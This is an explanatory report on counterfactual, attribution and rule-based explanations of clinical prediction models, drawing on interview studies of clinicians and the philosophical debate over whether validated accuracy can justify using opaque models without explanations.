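# Counterfactual explanations in clinical machine learning and the requirements of transparency and reliability

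## What is a counterfactual explanation of a medical prediction?

A counterfactual explanation states how the input to a prediction model would have to differ for the output to change in a given way. In medicine, the input is a patient's data, and the output is usually a risk, a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. An explanation of an alert on a hospital ward might read, "Had this patient's respiratory rate been 25 instead of 28, there would have been no alert." The form comes mainly from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which was written with automated decisions such as loan refusals in mind. Other researchers have since applied it to medical models, many of which are too complicated for the doctors and nurses who act on them to understand. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and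 colleagues, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 66 per cent of physicians were using some form of machine learning by late 2024.

### From the chart to the alert

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that developers fit to the records of past patients and then apply to new ones. One example is eCARTv5, an early-warning system for general wards with clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. The model uses 97 values, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing records, the time of day and recent trends, to produce a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the patient will die or go to intensive care within the next 24 hours. Hospitals can set an alert at a chosen score. In a validation on 1.77 million past admissions,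 9 per cent of the scores at or above 93 preceded such an event. A nurse who gets an alert at that level therefore has to judge whether the patient is one of the minority who will deteriorate that day.

The score alone gives her little to judge by. With older systems, she could at least retrace the sum. A nurse can work out the Modified Early Warning Score by hand, and an earlier version of eCART used logistic regression, a weighted sum that fits in a spreadsheet. eCARTv5 uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees whose results are added up. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and corrects errors left by the earlier trees. eCARTv5 ranked patients by risk better than either of the older scores, but Churpek and colleagues concede that models of this kind are "complex and difficult to interpret".

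A model is opaque when people cannot follow its route from input to output. This can be true even when a hospital has full access to the model, because, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, tree ensembles and deep networks perform too many operations for anyone to read an input's role off the parameters. Opacity also comes in degrees. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, discuss one test of transparency, whether a person could carry out the whole computation in a reasonable time. Even a weighted sum fails this test if it has enough terms.

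Developers can respond by building a simpler model, or they can keep the opaque one and add a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the model has been trained and doesn't change it. Many post hoc methods need no access to the model's internal workings. They feed it altered inputs and record the outputs, usually for one patient at a time. The explanation therefore comes from a separate program and can be wrong about the model.

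### One alert explained in three ways

Take an invented patient on a general ward who is breathing 28 times a minute (12 to 20 is usual for an adult at rest) and has a blood lactate of 3 mmol/L. Lactate often rises when tissues get too little oxygen, and values above about 2 worry clinicians. An equally invented alarm model computes

logit of risk = −7 + 0.15 × respiratory rate + 0.8 × lactate

and raises an alert at a risk of 0.30 or more. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, risk ÷ (1 − risk), a scale on which a model can add up contributions and still convert any total back into a risk between 0 and 1. For this patient the sum is −7 + 4.2 + 2.4 = −0.4, which gives odds of about 0.67 and a risk of about 0.40. The alarm goes off.

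This alarm doesn't need a post hoc explanation. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The alarm is still a useful example because a reader can check each explanation against its formula, which no one can do with eCARTv5.

The counterfactual explanation is the sentence already quoted. At a respiratory rate of 25 and the same lactate, the logit is −0.85 and the risk is 0.299, just under the threshold. At 26 the risk is still 0.33 and the alert stands. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) calls a counterfactual valid when the altered input gets the desired output. This one is valid in that narrow sense, but so are others. With the respiratory rate left at 28, a lactate of 2.4 would also have ended the alert, and so would a rate of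 27 with a lactate of 2.6. Software chooses among the candidates by searching for the smallest change, which depends on how one weighs three breaths a minute against 0.6 mmol/L of lactate. A clinician who sees only the first candidate might wrongly suppose that lactate played no part in the alert. Wachter and colleagues warn against the same inference in cases of discrimination, where a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision.

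An attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee derive the score as the weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose the average patient on this ward has a respiratory rate of 18 and a lactate of 1.5. Then respiratory rate scores 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and lactate scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and together they raise the logit from the average patient's −3.1 (a risk of 4 per cent) to −0.4. The clinician can see from these scores that both findings raised the predicted risk, respiratory rate slightly more, but not how far either would have to fall for the alert to end, because the calculation doesn't include the alert threshold.

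The scores also depend on what the patient is compared with. On a ward for sicker patients, with an average respiratory rate of 24 and the same average lactate, the patient's breathing would score only 0.6 and lactate would rank first, although neither the patient nor the formula has changed. Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a linear model that includes sex as an input and uses all zeros as the comparison. Being male gets a score of 0 if the programmer codes male as 0 and −10 if the programmer codes male as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

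A rule-based explanation lists conditions under which the model keeps its output. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the best-known kind, short rules that are sufficient for a prediction with high probability. One such rule for the invented alarm is that there is an alert if the respiratory rate is at least 26 and lactate is at least 3. Everyone who meets both conditions has a risk of 0.33 or more, so the clinician knows that a rate of 26 or 27 would still have led to an alert. She can't infer anything from the rule about patients who don't meet both conditions. Someone with a respiratory rate of 20 and a lactate of 4.5 fails the first condition but has the same risk, 0.40. Rules are more useful with larger models, where a short rule means that dozens of unmentioned inputs could vary and the alert would probably remain.

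Attributions, rules and counterfactuals all become harder to read on a realistic model. Brown and colleagues applied them to a deep neural network that predicts deterioration on the ward from 55 inputs recorded at many points in time, with a cut-off at the 95th percentile of risk. In their example, the attribution highlights the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission, with a score 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The rule combines a lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours with three conditions at 25.8 hours: oxygen above the 21 per cent of ordinary air, a respiratory rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. In the counterfactual, a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, a higher systolic blood pressure and less delivered oxygen would together have put the patient below the cut-off.

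### Where the idea came from

Philosophers studied counterfactual statements long before anyone applied them to software. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces their use in machine learning to a 2014 paper by David Martens and Foster Provost on programs that label web pages as adult content. Its explanations listed the words without which a page would not have received the label. Wachter and colleagues generalised the idea to tables of numbers, a form that much patient data takes.

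They were responding to a legal dispute over whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that a useful explanation can leave out the model's internal logic and state which outside facts the decision depended on. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. They intended such statements to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different decision next time. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that telling people the extent to which a change in their data would have led to a different result could be an appropriate way to inform them.

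All three aims are set for the person the model makes a decision about, and they apply unequally to a clinician. The aim of understanding applies in part. She learns from a counterfactual one thing the alert depends on, though Verma and colleagues observe that counterfactuals do not explicitly answer the question "why".

Using counterfactuals to contest a prediction also works fairly well in medicine. Wachter and colleagues expected people to use them to look for errors in their data, and ward data are prone to errors. Many nurses count breaths for 15 seconds and multiply by four, so one miscounted breath can change the recorded rate from 24 to 28, and the invented alarm does not sound at 24. If a counterfactual depends on a difference of three breaths a minute, that is a good reason to count again for a full minute. Laboratory values can also be out of date. eCARTv5, for example, carries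 a lactate result forward for up to 24 hours if no newer one arrives.

The analogy with the loan fails for the third aim. The model's output determines whether the applicant gets the loan she wants, so anything that changes the output helps her, provided the bank keeps the same model. A lower score does not in itself help a patient, because the score is a forecast and can change without any change in the outcome it predicts.

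### The model and the patient

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual explanation describes what a model "believes", which need not match reality. They give the example of a man who trusts people because they are Capricorns. He would trust them less if they had been born in another month, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

The paper also has a medical example, a small neural network that scores the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs. According to one of the resulting counterfactuals, a woman's risk score would be 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin were 154.3. The paper compares such statements to the risk factors that doctors already discuss with patients, such as a body mass index above 40. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because doctors have evidence about obesity from outside any one model, whereas the figure of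 154.3 comes only from the network. The paper later adds that counterfactuals generated from an accurate causal model may help medical professionals choose an intervention, but its own method uses no causal model.

A causal counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened to the patient if something in the world had been different. It differs in kind from a counterfactual explanation, even when the wording is nearly the same. Shmueli and colleagues explain the difference using the two halves of an if-then sentence. A researcher who studies causes fixes the "if" (the patient gets the drug) and wants to know the "then" (does she survive?). Someone explaining a model instead fixes the "then" (no alert) and searches for an "if" that produces it.

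The two also differ in how they can be checked. To check the explanation, one runs the model again with the altered number. A causal claim about the patient can't be checked this way, because she either got the drug or did not, and the other outcome stays unobserved. Researchers therefore estimate causal effects as averages over groups, under assumptions that they cannot fully test. A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem because it concerns only the model, whose predictions rest on correlations in past records. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction for a common form of attribution, which is based on intervening on the model's inputs and not on the real-world quantities they represent.

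The wording of a counterfactual explanation does not show whether it makes a causal claim about the world, and readers tend to assume that it does. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) warns that common explanations are easily misread as causal statements about the world because they sound causal. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) cites psychological findings that counterfactual explanations often convey causal relations, and adds that most algorithms that generate them ignore the causal structure of the world.

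Counterfactual explanations can easily be read as medical advice. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, from March 2026, gives the example of a patient whose prediction would drop to low risk if LDL cholesterol fell by about 30 mg/dL and ST-segment depression shrank from 1.8 to 0.4. It presents these changes as goals for doctor and patient to discuss, if they are medically possible. Doctors do treat cholesterol, but ST-segment depression is a sign of heart trouble on the electrocardiogram. If staff took the counterfactual from Brown and colleagues' ward model as advice, a nurse would even turn down the oxygen.

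The statement about the invented patient is correct in the narrow sense that a respiratory rate of 25 would not have triggered an alert, which simple arithmetic confirms. What can the clinician at the bedside conclude from it?

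## Which facts do clinicians need behind a recommendation?

On its own, the counterfactual about the respiratory rate would hardly change what a doctor does next. A doctor seeing the invented patient looks for a disease that explains both the fast breathing and the raised lactate. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, would explain both. A clot in the lungs might too, as might an asthma attack treated with a lot of salbutamol, an inhaled drug that can itself raise lactate. A fever and a productive cough would suggest infection, and a swollen calf would suggest a clot. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, describe this kind of diagnosis as inference to the best explanation. The doctor infers the disease that best explains the signs, which requires her to compare it with others.

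Treatment recommendations rely on evidence from other patients. Seneviratne, Das and colleagues (2023) write in *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations* that a doctor who follows a guideline has to accept that the recommendation is relevant to her patient, that the studies behind it are good enough, and that their participants were similar enough to her patient. The paper's example from diabetes care is a chart that overlays a patient's values on those of a trial population. One patient falls within the trial's usual range on almost every measure. Another is younger than the trial's age range, so the doctor can see at a glance that the trial doesn't apply to him.

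The patient's wishes can change the decision even when the diagnosis is not in doubt. An 88-year-old man who has refused intensive care may need a different plan from another patient with the same infection.

Neither the alarm's risk score nor the counterfactual contains any of this.

### What clinicians ask for

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands with 2 to 30 years of experience. Their fields included general practice, oncology, radiology, obstetrics and surgery. Each clinician talked for half an hour about how their field uses AI, their hopes and fears about it, and the role of trust. The interviewer then showed them a toy example with an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule-based model, and asked what a good explanation should be like.

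Much of the information clinicians wanted was about the model as a whole. In about half of the interviews, the clinician brought up the data the developers had used, the sample size or the validation method without being asked. Doctors ask similar questions about drug trials. Interviewees also wanted to know how certain the model was about the patient in front of them. Two of the eight worried that the data leave out patients' wishes and beliefs, which one of them called "soft features". One interviewee said that a doctor may trust a device and still be uneasy about taking responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought".

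These clinicians had almost no AI decision support in their daily work, so they were describing needs they expected to have. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) came closer to practice in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Ten of the 14 wanted explanations they could act on, such as the trend in a vital sign. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses, and six wanted the level of certainty or a warning about possible bias. A senior nurse saw little value in length of stay as an explanation, since staff already know that long stays bring complications.

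The researchers also showed clinicians the same correct alert with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that later set off the alarm at the top of its list, while the second left it out. The clinicians were largely untroubled because the alert was right and they would have examined the patient either way.

That tolerance makes sense when an alert leads only to a bedside visit. It would be riskier for a treatment recommendation, because the right drug may depend on the reason for the recommendation. One senior doctor in the study would trust such a tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. The study used only correct alerts, so it can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false one.

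Clinicians' need for reasons also varies with the case. In work on sepsis decisions, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) found that clinicians valued AI in straightforward cases only if it reinforced the guideline-based approach they already trusted. In complex cases, their doubts about whether the system had accounted for every relevant factor affected how they acted on its advice.

### Questions about facts and what-if questions

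An accurate explanation may not answer the user's question. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) presents a machine-readable catalogue that helps software designers match types of explanation to users' questions. It has nine types, drawn from the literature, and the team applied it to diabetes care. The catalogue doesn't divide the types into facts and hypotheticals, but its sample questions make that division easy to draw.

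| Type of explanation | A clinician's question | What the answer consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Which earlier cases led to this recommendation? | Facts about similar patients |
| Contextual | What else about the situation prompted it? | Facts about the patient and the setting |
| Everyday | Why does this option make sense? | General knowledge and experience |
| Scientific | Which studies support it? | Published evidence |
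| Statistical | What share of people with this condition recovered? | Frequencies in groups of patients |
| Trace-based | Which steps led the system to it? | Facts about the system |
| Contrastive | Why this drug and not the one I usually choose? | Facts for one option, and facts that would have favoured the other |
| Counterfactual | What if this value had been different? | A hypothetical input and the new recommendation |
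| Simulation-based | What will happen if I follow the advice? | A hypothetical course of events |

Six of the nine types of explanation require facts, two require hypotheticals, and contrastive explanations require some of each. How often clinicians want each type is less clear. *Designing for AI Explainability in Clinical Context* (Gruen, Chari and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team consulted three diabetes specialists, built a prototype from their answers, and then watched clinicians use it on a complicated patient. Chari and colleagues report that everyday and contextual explanations made up more than half of those needed. The everyday ones were often "clinical pearls", rules of thumb from experience. Yet Seneviratne and colleagues, an overlapping team, later named contrastive, counterfactual and contextual explanations as the most common, apparently based on the same study.

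Even clinicians who want counterfactuals may not want the kind that Wachter and colleagues proposed. *Explanation Ontology in Action* (2020) works through the question "What if the patient had an ASCVD risk factor?", where ASCVD is disease caused by hardened arteries. To answer it, the system has to combine the new fact with the rest of the patient's record, consult the American Diabetes Association's guidelines and identify a suitable drug. The clinician, not the software, chooses the hypothetical change, and medical evidence supports the answer. A diabetes specialist's what-if questions are therefore weak evidence of demand for counterfactual explanations of Wachter's kind.

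### The patient's questions

The doctor must also be able to answer the patient. Ploug and Holm follow the philosopher John Passmore in holding that an explanation must resolve a particular puzzlement. They imagine a patient who asks why staff used a contrast agent for her ultrasound scan. Explaining how the agent reflects sound would answer the question as she worded it, but she may have wanted to know whether the doctors suspect cancer and whether the agent has side effects.

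Ploug and Holm list questions that a patient might reasonably ask after a diagnosis involving AI. Does all the evidence point towards this disease? What alternatives did you consider? What did the AI advise, and why did you follow it? How good is it, and did anyone validate it on people like me? They developed the list by analysis and did not survey patients, but the questions closely resemble those of the Dutch clinicians.

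They trace such questions to a wish for certainty, to surprise, or to suspicion. A patient who wants certainty needs to hear how accurate the advice is and why the doctor relied on it. A surprised patient, perhaps one whose neighbour had the same symptoms but got another diagnosis, needs to hear why that other diagnosis doesn't fit. A suspicious patient may care most about who profits from the software, and might want a way to contest the diagnosis, such as a second opinion, more than an explanation.

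Ploug and Holm conclude that current explanation methods leave many of these questions unanswered. They overstate part of their case by treating most methods, including the popular attribution method LIME, as general accounts of a system, although LIME can explain a single prediction, as counterfactuals do. Their point about alternatives is stronger. If a model only predicts sepsis or no sepsis, no explanation of its output will show why the doctor ruled out a clot in the lungs. They also warn that the patient usually gets a "doubly simplified" account, because the explanation method simplifies the model and the doctor then simplifies the explanation.

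### Weighing a model's reasons

The model's own reasons can still be useful to a doctor. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Critical Engagement* that a doctor who can see these reasons can treat the model somewhat like a colleague. She assesses the reasons, compares them with her own and decides whether to change her mind. They call this critical engagement, and they think it improves her later decisions as well as the current one.

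One definition makes transparency relative to a person. A model's decision-making is transparent to a practitioner if and only if some feature of the process makes it practical for her, with her training and resources, to know its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning any information that could make a difference to her goals, such as meeting the patient's needs. A formula that only a statistician can read is therefore not transparent to most clinicians. A post hoc explanation can provide transparency, but only if it closely matches how the model works.

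In the paper's main example, a doctor plans treatment X and the model recommends treatment Y. She finds that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity. She looks further and learns that people of this ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, so she revises her plan. If the model were opaque, she would have to choose between her own judgement, which is probably worse if the model is very accurate, and a recommendation she doesn't understand.

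The example is persuasive, but the explanation only directs the doctor to ethnicity. The justification for treatment Y comes from the genetics, which she had to look up, and the same search could have shown that the model was wrong. To engage critically with a recommendation, clinicians therefore need a true account of the model and, separately, medical facts to judge it by.

Lim and colleagues discuss a harder case from earlier critics. A model recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a man named Hal, and the explanation shows that it gave great weight to his liking for badminton. Lim and colleagues reply that his doctor could take badminton as a sign of an active life and use it to start a conversation about what he values. This reply is weak because nothing in the explanation shows that badminton stands for an active life, and elsewhere they warn against doctors filling in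 the gaps in a model's reasoning themselves.

A second program could write a sound medical justification for each recommendation without using the model's actual reasons. Lim and colleagues accept that this could sometimes help, but they compare such a program to a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions, and who can make a good case even for the bad ones. Correct medical facts are therefore not enough if the reader mistakes them for the model's reasons.

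They argue that hospitals have a reason to prefer transparent models, but that greater accuracy or speed may outweigh it. They don't claim that transparency is necessary, and they expect it to matter less in emergencies, when there is little time to think. They leave open whether any explanation of a powerful opaque model can be faithful enough to count.

### What happened when clinicians checked the grounds

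In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) observed something like critical engagement in three hospital departments. Their system, AICare, predicts death within a year for patients on dialysis for kidney failure, and preterm birth for women carrying more than one baby. It plots the patient's risk over past visits and ranks the inputs by importance. A language model adds a short written summary, and another chart compares the patient with others. Sixteen doctors, nurses and trainees (13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics) each judged five cases with AICare and five from a plain summary of the same kind of record.

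Senior clinicians did most of the checking. In the 12 usable screen recordings, they used the pointer to inspect individual points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for juniors. One chief physician called her use of the system "a process of verification and comparison". An attending physician who normally watched albumin and potassium noticed that AICare emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone, and said that such a difference would lead her to consult the literature. Lim and colleagues hope for this kind of learning.

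Other reasons made clinicians doubt the system. A chief physician distrusted it when it prioritized cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, because she thought this contradicted medical knowledge. A senior nurse suspected that it gave too much weight to uric acid. In one case the written summary flagged a digestive disease although the recorded value was zero, and a chief physician said doctors can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

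Confidence rose with AICare from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale across all 16 participants, a statistically significant change (p = 0.018). Accuracy is harder to judge, because Zhu and colleagues could compare it only for eight nephrology staff at one hospital. Their accuracy rose from 62.5 per cent without AICare (25 of 40 judgements correct) to 72.5 per cent with it (29 of 40), but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.619). The five senior staff improved from 14 to 20 correct out of 25, while the three juniors fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. The model alone got eight of the ten cases right.

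With AICare, the clinicians became more confident but not measurably more accurate. Zhu and colleagues attribute the added confidence to checking, but the juniors, who checked least, gained at least as much confidence as the seniors. The study also can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because participants without AICare saw neither predictions nor explanations. AICare did not offer counterfactuals, but the team plans a feature that would let clinicians change a laboratory value and see how the risk curve changes. The clinician would again have to choose which change to test.

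### Five requirements

No explanation of a single prediction can meet every need described so far. Developers have to report the training data and validation results separately from the explanation, and the patient's wishes have to come from the patient. Clinicians can reasonably demand that the explanation itself meet five requirements. The list is this report's own synthesis, and no single source sets out all five.

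1. Supporting facts. The clinician needs the patient findings and the medical evidence that speak for the recommendation, including whatever counts against the main alternatives. She would cite the same facts to a colleague or to the patient. AICare's summary broke this requirement when it flagged a digestive disease on a recorded value of zero.

2. Fidelity. The explanation has to be true of how the model behaves, or the clinician ends up weighing reasons that played no part in the output. Suppose an explanation of the invented alarm named only the patient's breathing and added that lactate made no difference. Both findings would be real, but the claim about lactate would be false of the formula, and a nurse who believed it might not bother to repeat an outdated lactate test.

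3. Stability. Similar patients, repeated runs and retrained models should yield similar explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues note that post hoc explanations can react too strongly to small changes in the input. Repeated runs can cause trouble as well. For the invented patient, software might suggest a lower respiratory rate in the evening and a lower lactate the next morning. The night nurse and the day doctor would then have different reasons for the same alert, although neither the patient nor the model had changed.

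4. Medical correctness. What the explanation suggests about disease or treatment has to be true of patients. Among people on dialysis, those with low creatinine, a waste product of muscle, tend to die sooner, partly because low values often reflect wasted muscles. A model can learn this pattern, and a perfectly faithful explanation might then state that a higher creatinine would have lowered the predicted risk. A doctor who took this as advice and shortened the dialysis sessions would raise the creatinine and harm the patient.

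5. Help in detecting error. Clinicians who see the explanation should reject wrong advice and accept right advice more often than those who don't see it. Imagine a model that blames a patient's breathlessness on heart failure when she has pneumonia, with an explanation that points to her swollen ankles. The swelling is real, and it makes the wrong diagnosis easier to believe. If doctors then treat her for heart failure more often than they would have without the explanation, it has failed this requirement. The danger is a real one: Röber and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations did not help participants to identify incorrect predictions.

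## Is proven accuracy enough without an explanation?

All five requirements assume that clinicians need an explanation, and some philosophers deny this. They argue that if good studies show a model is accurate, a doctor may rely on it as she relies on a drug, even if no one can explain why it works.

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Sune Holm, 2023; not Ploug's co-author) defines two views. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output once the model has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she also gets a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced that output. The two views can't both be true, but both could be false, because a clinician might need more than test results without needing an explanation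 of the individual output.

### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London made the case for validation in 2019, pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) discusses London's argument and adds the example of citrus fruit, which protected sailors from scurvy long before anyone knew why.

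London argues that medical theories are often less trustworthy than the trials that test them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually proved them wrong. Pierce and colleagues describe a similar mistake with dopamine. It makes patients pass more urine, so doctors gave it to prevent acute kidney injury, until trials linked it to more kidney injury and deaths.

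Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. A clinician is justified in relying on a drug, test or device for a task if good studies show that it does the task better than the alternatives for patients like hers, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. Such studies can test an opaque model, because they need only its outputs and what happened to the patients.
3. An explanation doesn't show that an output is right. A model can be wrong for reasons that sound sensible and right for reasons that no doctor would have thought of.
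4. Where the most accurate model is opaque, insisting on one that people can follow means more missed diagnoses and more needless tests.
5. Therefore a clinician is justified in using an opaque model, without an explanation, for any task in which it has passed such studies, and a general rule against doing so would harm patients.

London attaches conditions to this conclusion. He wants regulators to restrict each model to the tasks on which studies have shown it to be accurate. He also wants trials comparing the model with usual care before hospitals adopt it, and audits afterwards.

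Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable in this sense, staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right. Four kinds of evidence can show reliability:

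- verification against known solutions and validation against experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result merely reflects some quirk of the model;
- a record of successful and failed uses;
- the judgement of experts.

In their later *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) add that the list is open and that trust comes in degrees. They also expect physicians to understand the input data and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable.

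Their main objection to transparency is that it leads to a regress. If a second program displays the workings of an opaque model as a heat map or a decision tree, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This objection is serious for any method that builds a simplified copy of the model. It has less force against a counterfactual explanation, which anyone with access to the model can check on the model itself.

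### Why a model is not quite like aspirin

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model's accuracy may change over time, whereas a drug's mechanism does not. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that grades the severity of cancers and has learned that patients from one postal district, where there is a toxic factory, tend to have more severe ones. When a scan is unclear, the model is rightly more likely to give a serious diagnosis if the patient lives there. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still makes the same adjustment, and some residents have operations they don't need.

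A model that is accurate at one hospital may also be less accurate at another. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) lists the usual causes as differences in cameras, patients and data labelling. A model may also have learned to rely on features that are not signs of disease. Grote cites an assessment of models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these models relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders.

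*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90 per cent accurate after training on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs. In real clinics, many photographs were blurred or badly lit. The system often couldn't read them, and it became a burden to the nurses.

All these cases show that a hospital has to validate a model locally and keep doing so, but not that it needs explanations. Véliz and colleagues themselves say that only randomised trials would expose the overtreatment in their example. Theunissen and Browning's discussion of the pulse oximeter, the finger clip that estimates blood oxygen, even supports London's view. People have a good understanding of how it works, yet it often overestimates oxygen in patients with darker skin, which researchers established by comparing its readings with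 arterial blood samples.

The cases do make premise 1 harder to apply. A doctor can usually judge whether her patient resembles the people in a drug trial, because she knows that age, kidney function and other medicines matter. With an opaque model, she doesn't know which resemblances matter, and they might include the make of the X-ray machine.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers use explanations to discard medically implausible models before paying for a trial or involving any patients. Three of the paper's four authors also carried out the interviews with Dutch clinicians. The paper calls the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since thorough testing should be the default and the need for explanation is a separate matter. It instead compares medical AI to X-ray machines, which hospitals let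 only trained specialists operate because someone has to know how the equipment can fail.

### Does a shared decision need the model's reasons?

Holm's defence of the Explanation View starts from evidence-based medicine, which combines the best research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. It is usually paired with shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together using the same information. Holm takes a test case from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts the removal of both breasts first and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it predicts a better outcome from this operation than from the alternatives. Holm thinks she needs to know that before she can decide.

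Holm's argument that validation isn't enough applies only to decisions that doctor and patient should share. It doesn't cover, for instance, a model used only to choose which scan a radiologist reads first.

Even for shared decisions, the argument proves less than Holm wants. The woman needs to know how likely the cancer is to return after each operation, how certain those figures are, and what living with each result would be like. She can learn much of this from trials and follow-up studies, whereas a faithful account of the model's reasoning might show only that it gave great weight to her age and the size of the tumour. Durán and Jongsma argue that a system that recommends a single treatment threatens a patient's autonomy because it gives her no choice, not because it is opaque. They would have it rank several suitable treatments, with the system or the doctor supplying the risks and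 side effects. The doctor would then have to explain the treatments rather than the algorithm.

Véliz and colleagues point out that a recommendation for chemotherapy may include a judgement about how much pain an extra year of life is worth, and that neither doctor nor patient can find this judgement in an opaque system. This problem, which a ranked list doesn't solve, is a good reason to demand that developers state what the system was built to maximise. But one such statement covers every patient, so it isn't the post hoc explanation that Holm's definition requires.

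Holm adds that no output is enough to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on what the patient values. That is true, but it applies equally to an output with an excellent explanation.

### Disagreeing with a model that is right 95 per cent of the time

The Validation View looks weakest when a clinician has her own reasons to think that the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right about whether patients have a certain disease 95 per cent of the time, a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, and the doctor disagrees with the model about a patient. Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors will have a prima facie duty, one that other considerations can outweigh, to align their verdicts with those of systems that outperform them.

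On average this is good advice. If the model and the doctor make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 230 of every 1,000 patients, and the model will be right on about 190 of those, or 83 per cent. If their mistakes aren't independent, the percentage changes, but the model is still right in most of the disagreements, because it is more accurate and there are only two possible answers.

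The doctor still can't conclude that this man's diagnosis is 95 per cent certain. His case is disputed, so 83 per cent is a closer estimate. The figure also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the model detects 95 per cent of people who have the disease and correctly clears 95 per cent of those who don't. If one patient in 100 has it, then among 10,000 patients the model will find 95 of the 100 who are ill and raise 495 false alarms, so only 16 per cent of its positive results will be correct.

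The doctor may infer that her patient belongs to a group in which the model is usually right. Pierce and colleagues similarly hold that accuracy justifies using a system across the whole group but can't reveal that it has gone wrong in one patient. To detect such an error, the doctor needs evidence about that patient. Suppose that in 30 of the 230 disagreements she knows something specific that isn't in the model's data, such as that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, and that she is right in 25 of those 30. If she overrules the model only in these cases, the two together get 970 patients right, compared with 950 for the model alone. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, they get 800 right, the same number she would get right without it.

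*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) uses the term "reconciliation problem" for the difficulty of settling such disputes rationally. An explanation can help the doctor if it shows that the diagnosis depends on the result from the mixed-up sample, though she might also discover the mix-up without one by reading the chart. But if an explanation names a factor she finds odd, it can mislead her into overruling the model in some of the other 200 disagreements, even though the model is right in 185 of them. Part of the model's advantage may come from patterns that doctors haven't noticed, and those will look odd to her.

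The Explanation View therefore goes too far in requiring an explanation. The Validation View is right about the general policy, as long as doctors still take known errors into account, such as a blood sample that came from another patient.

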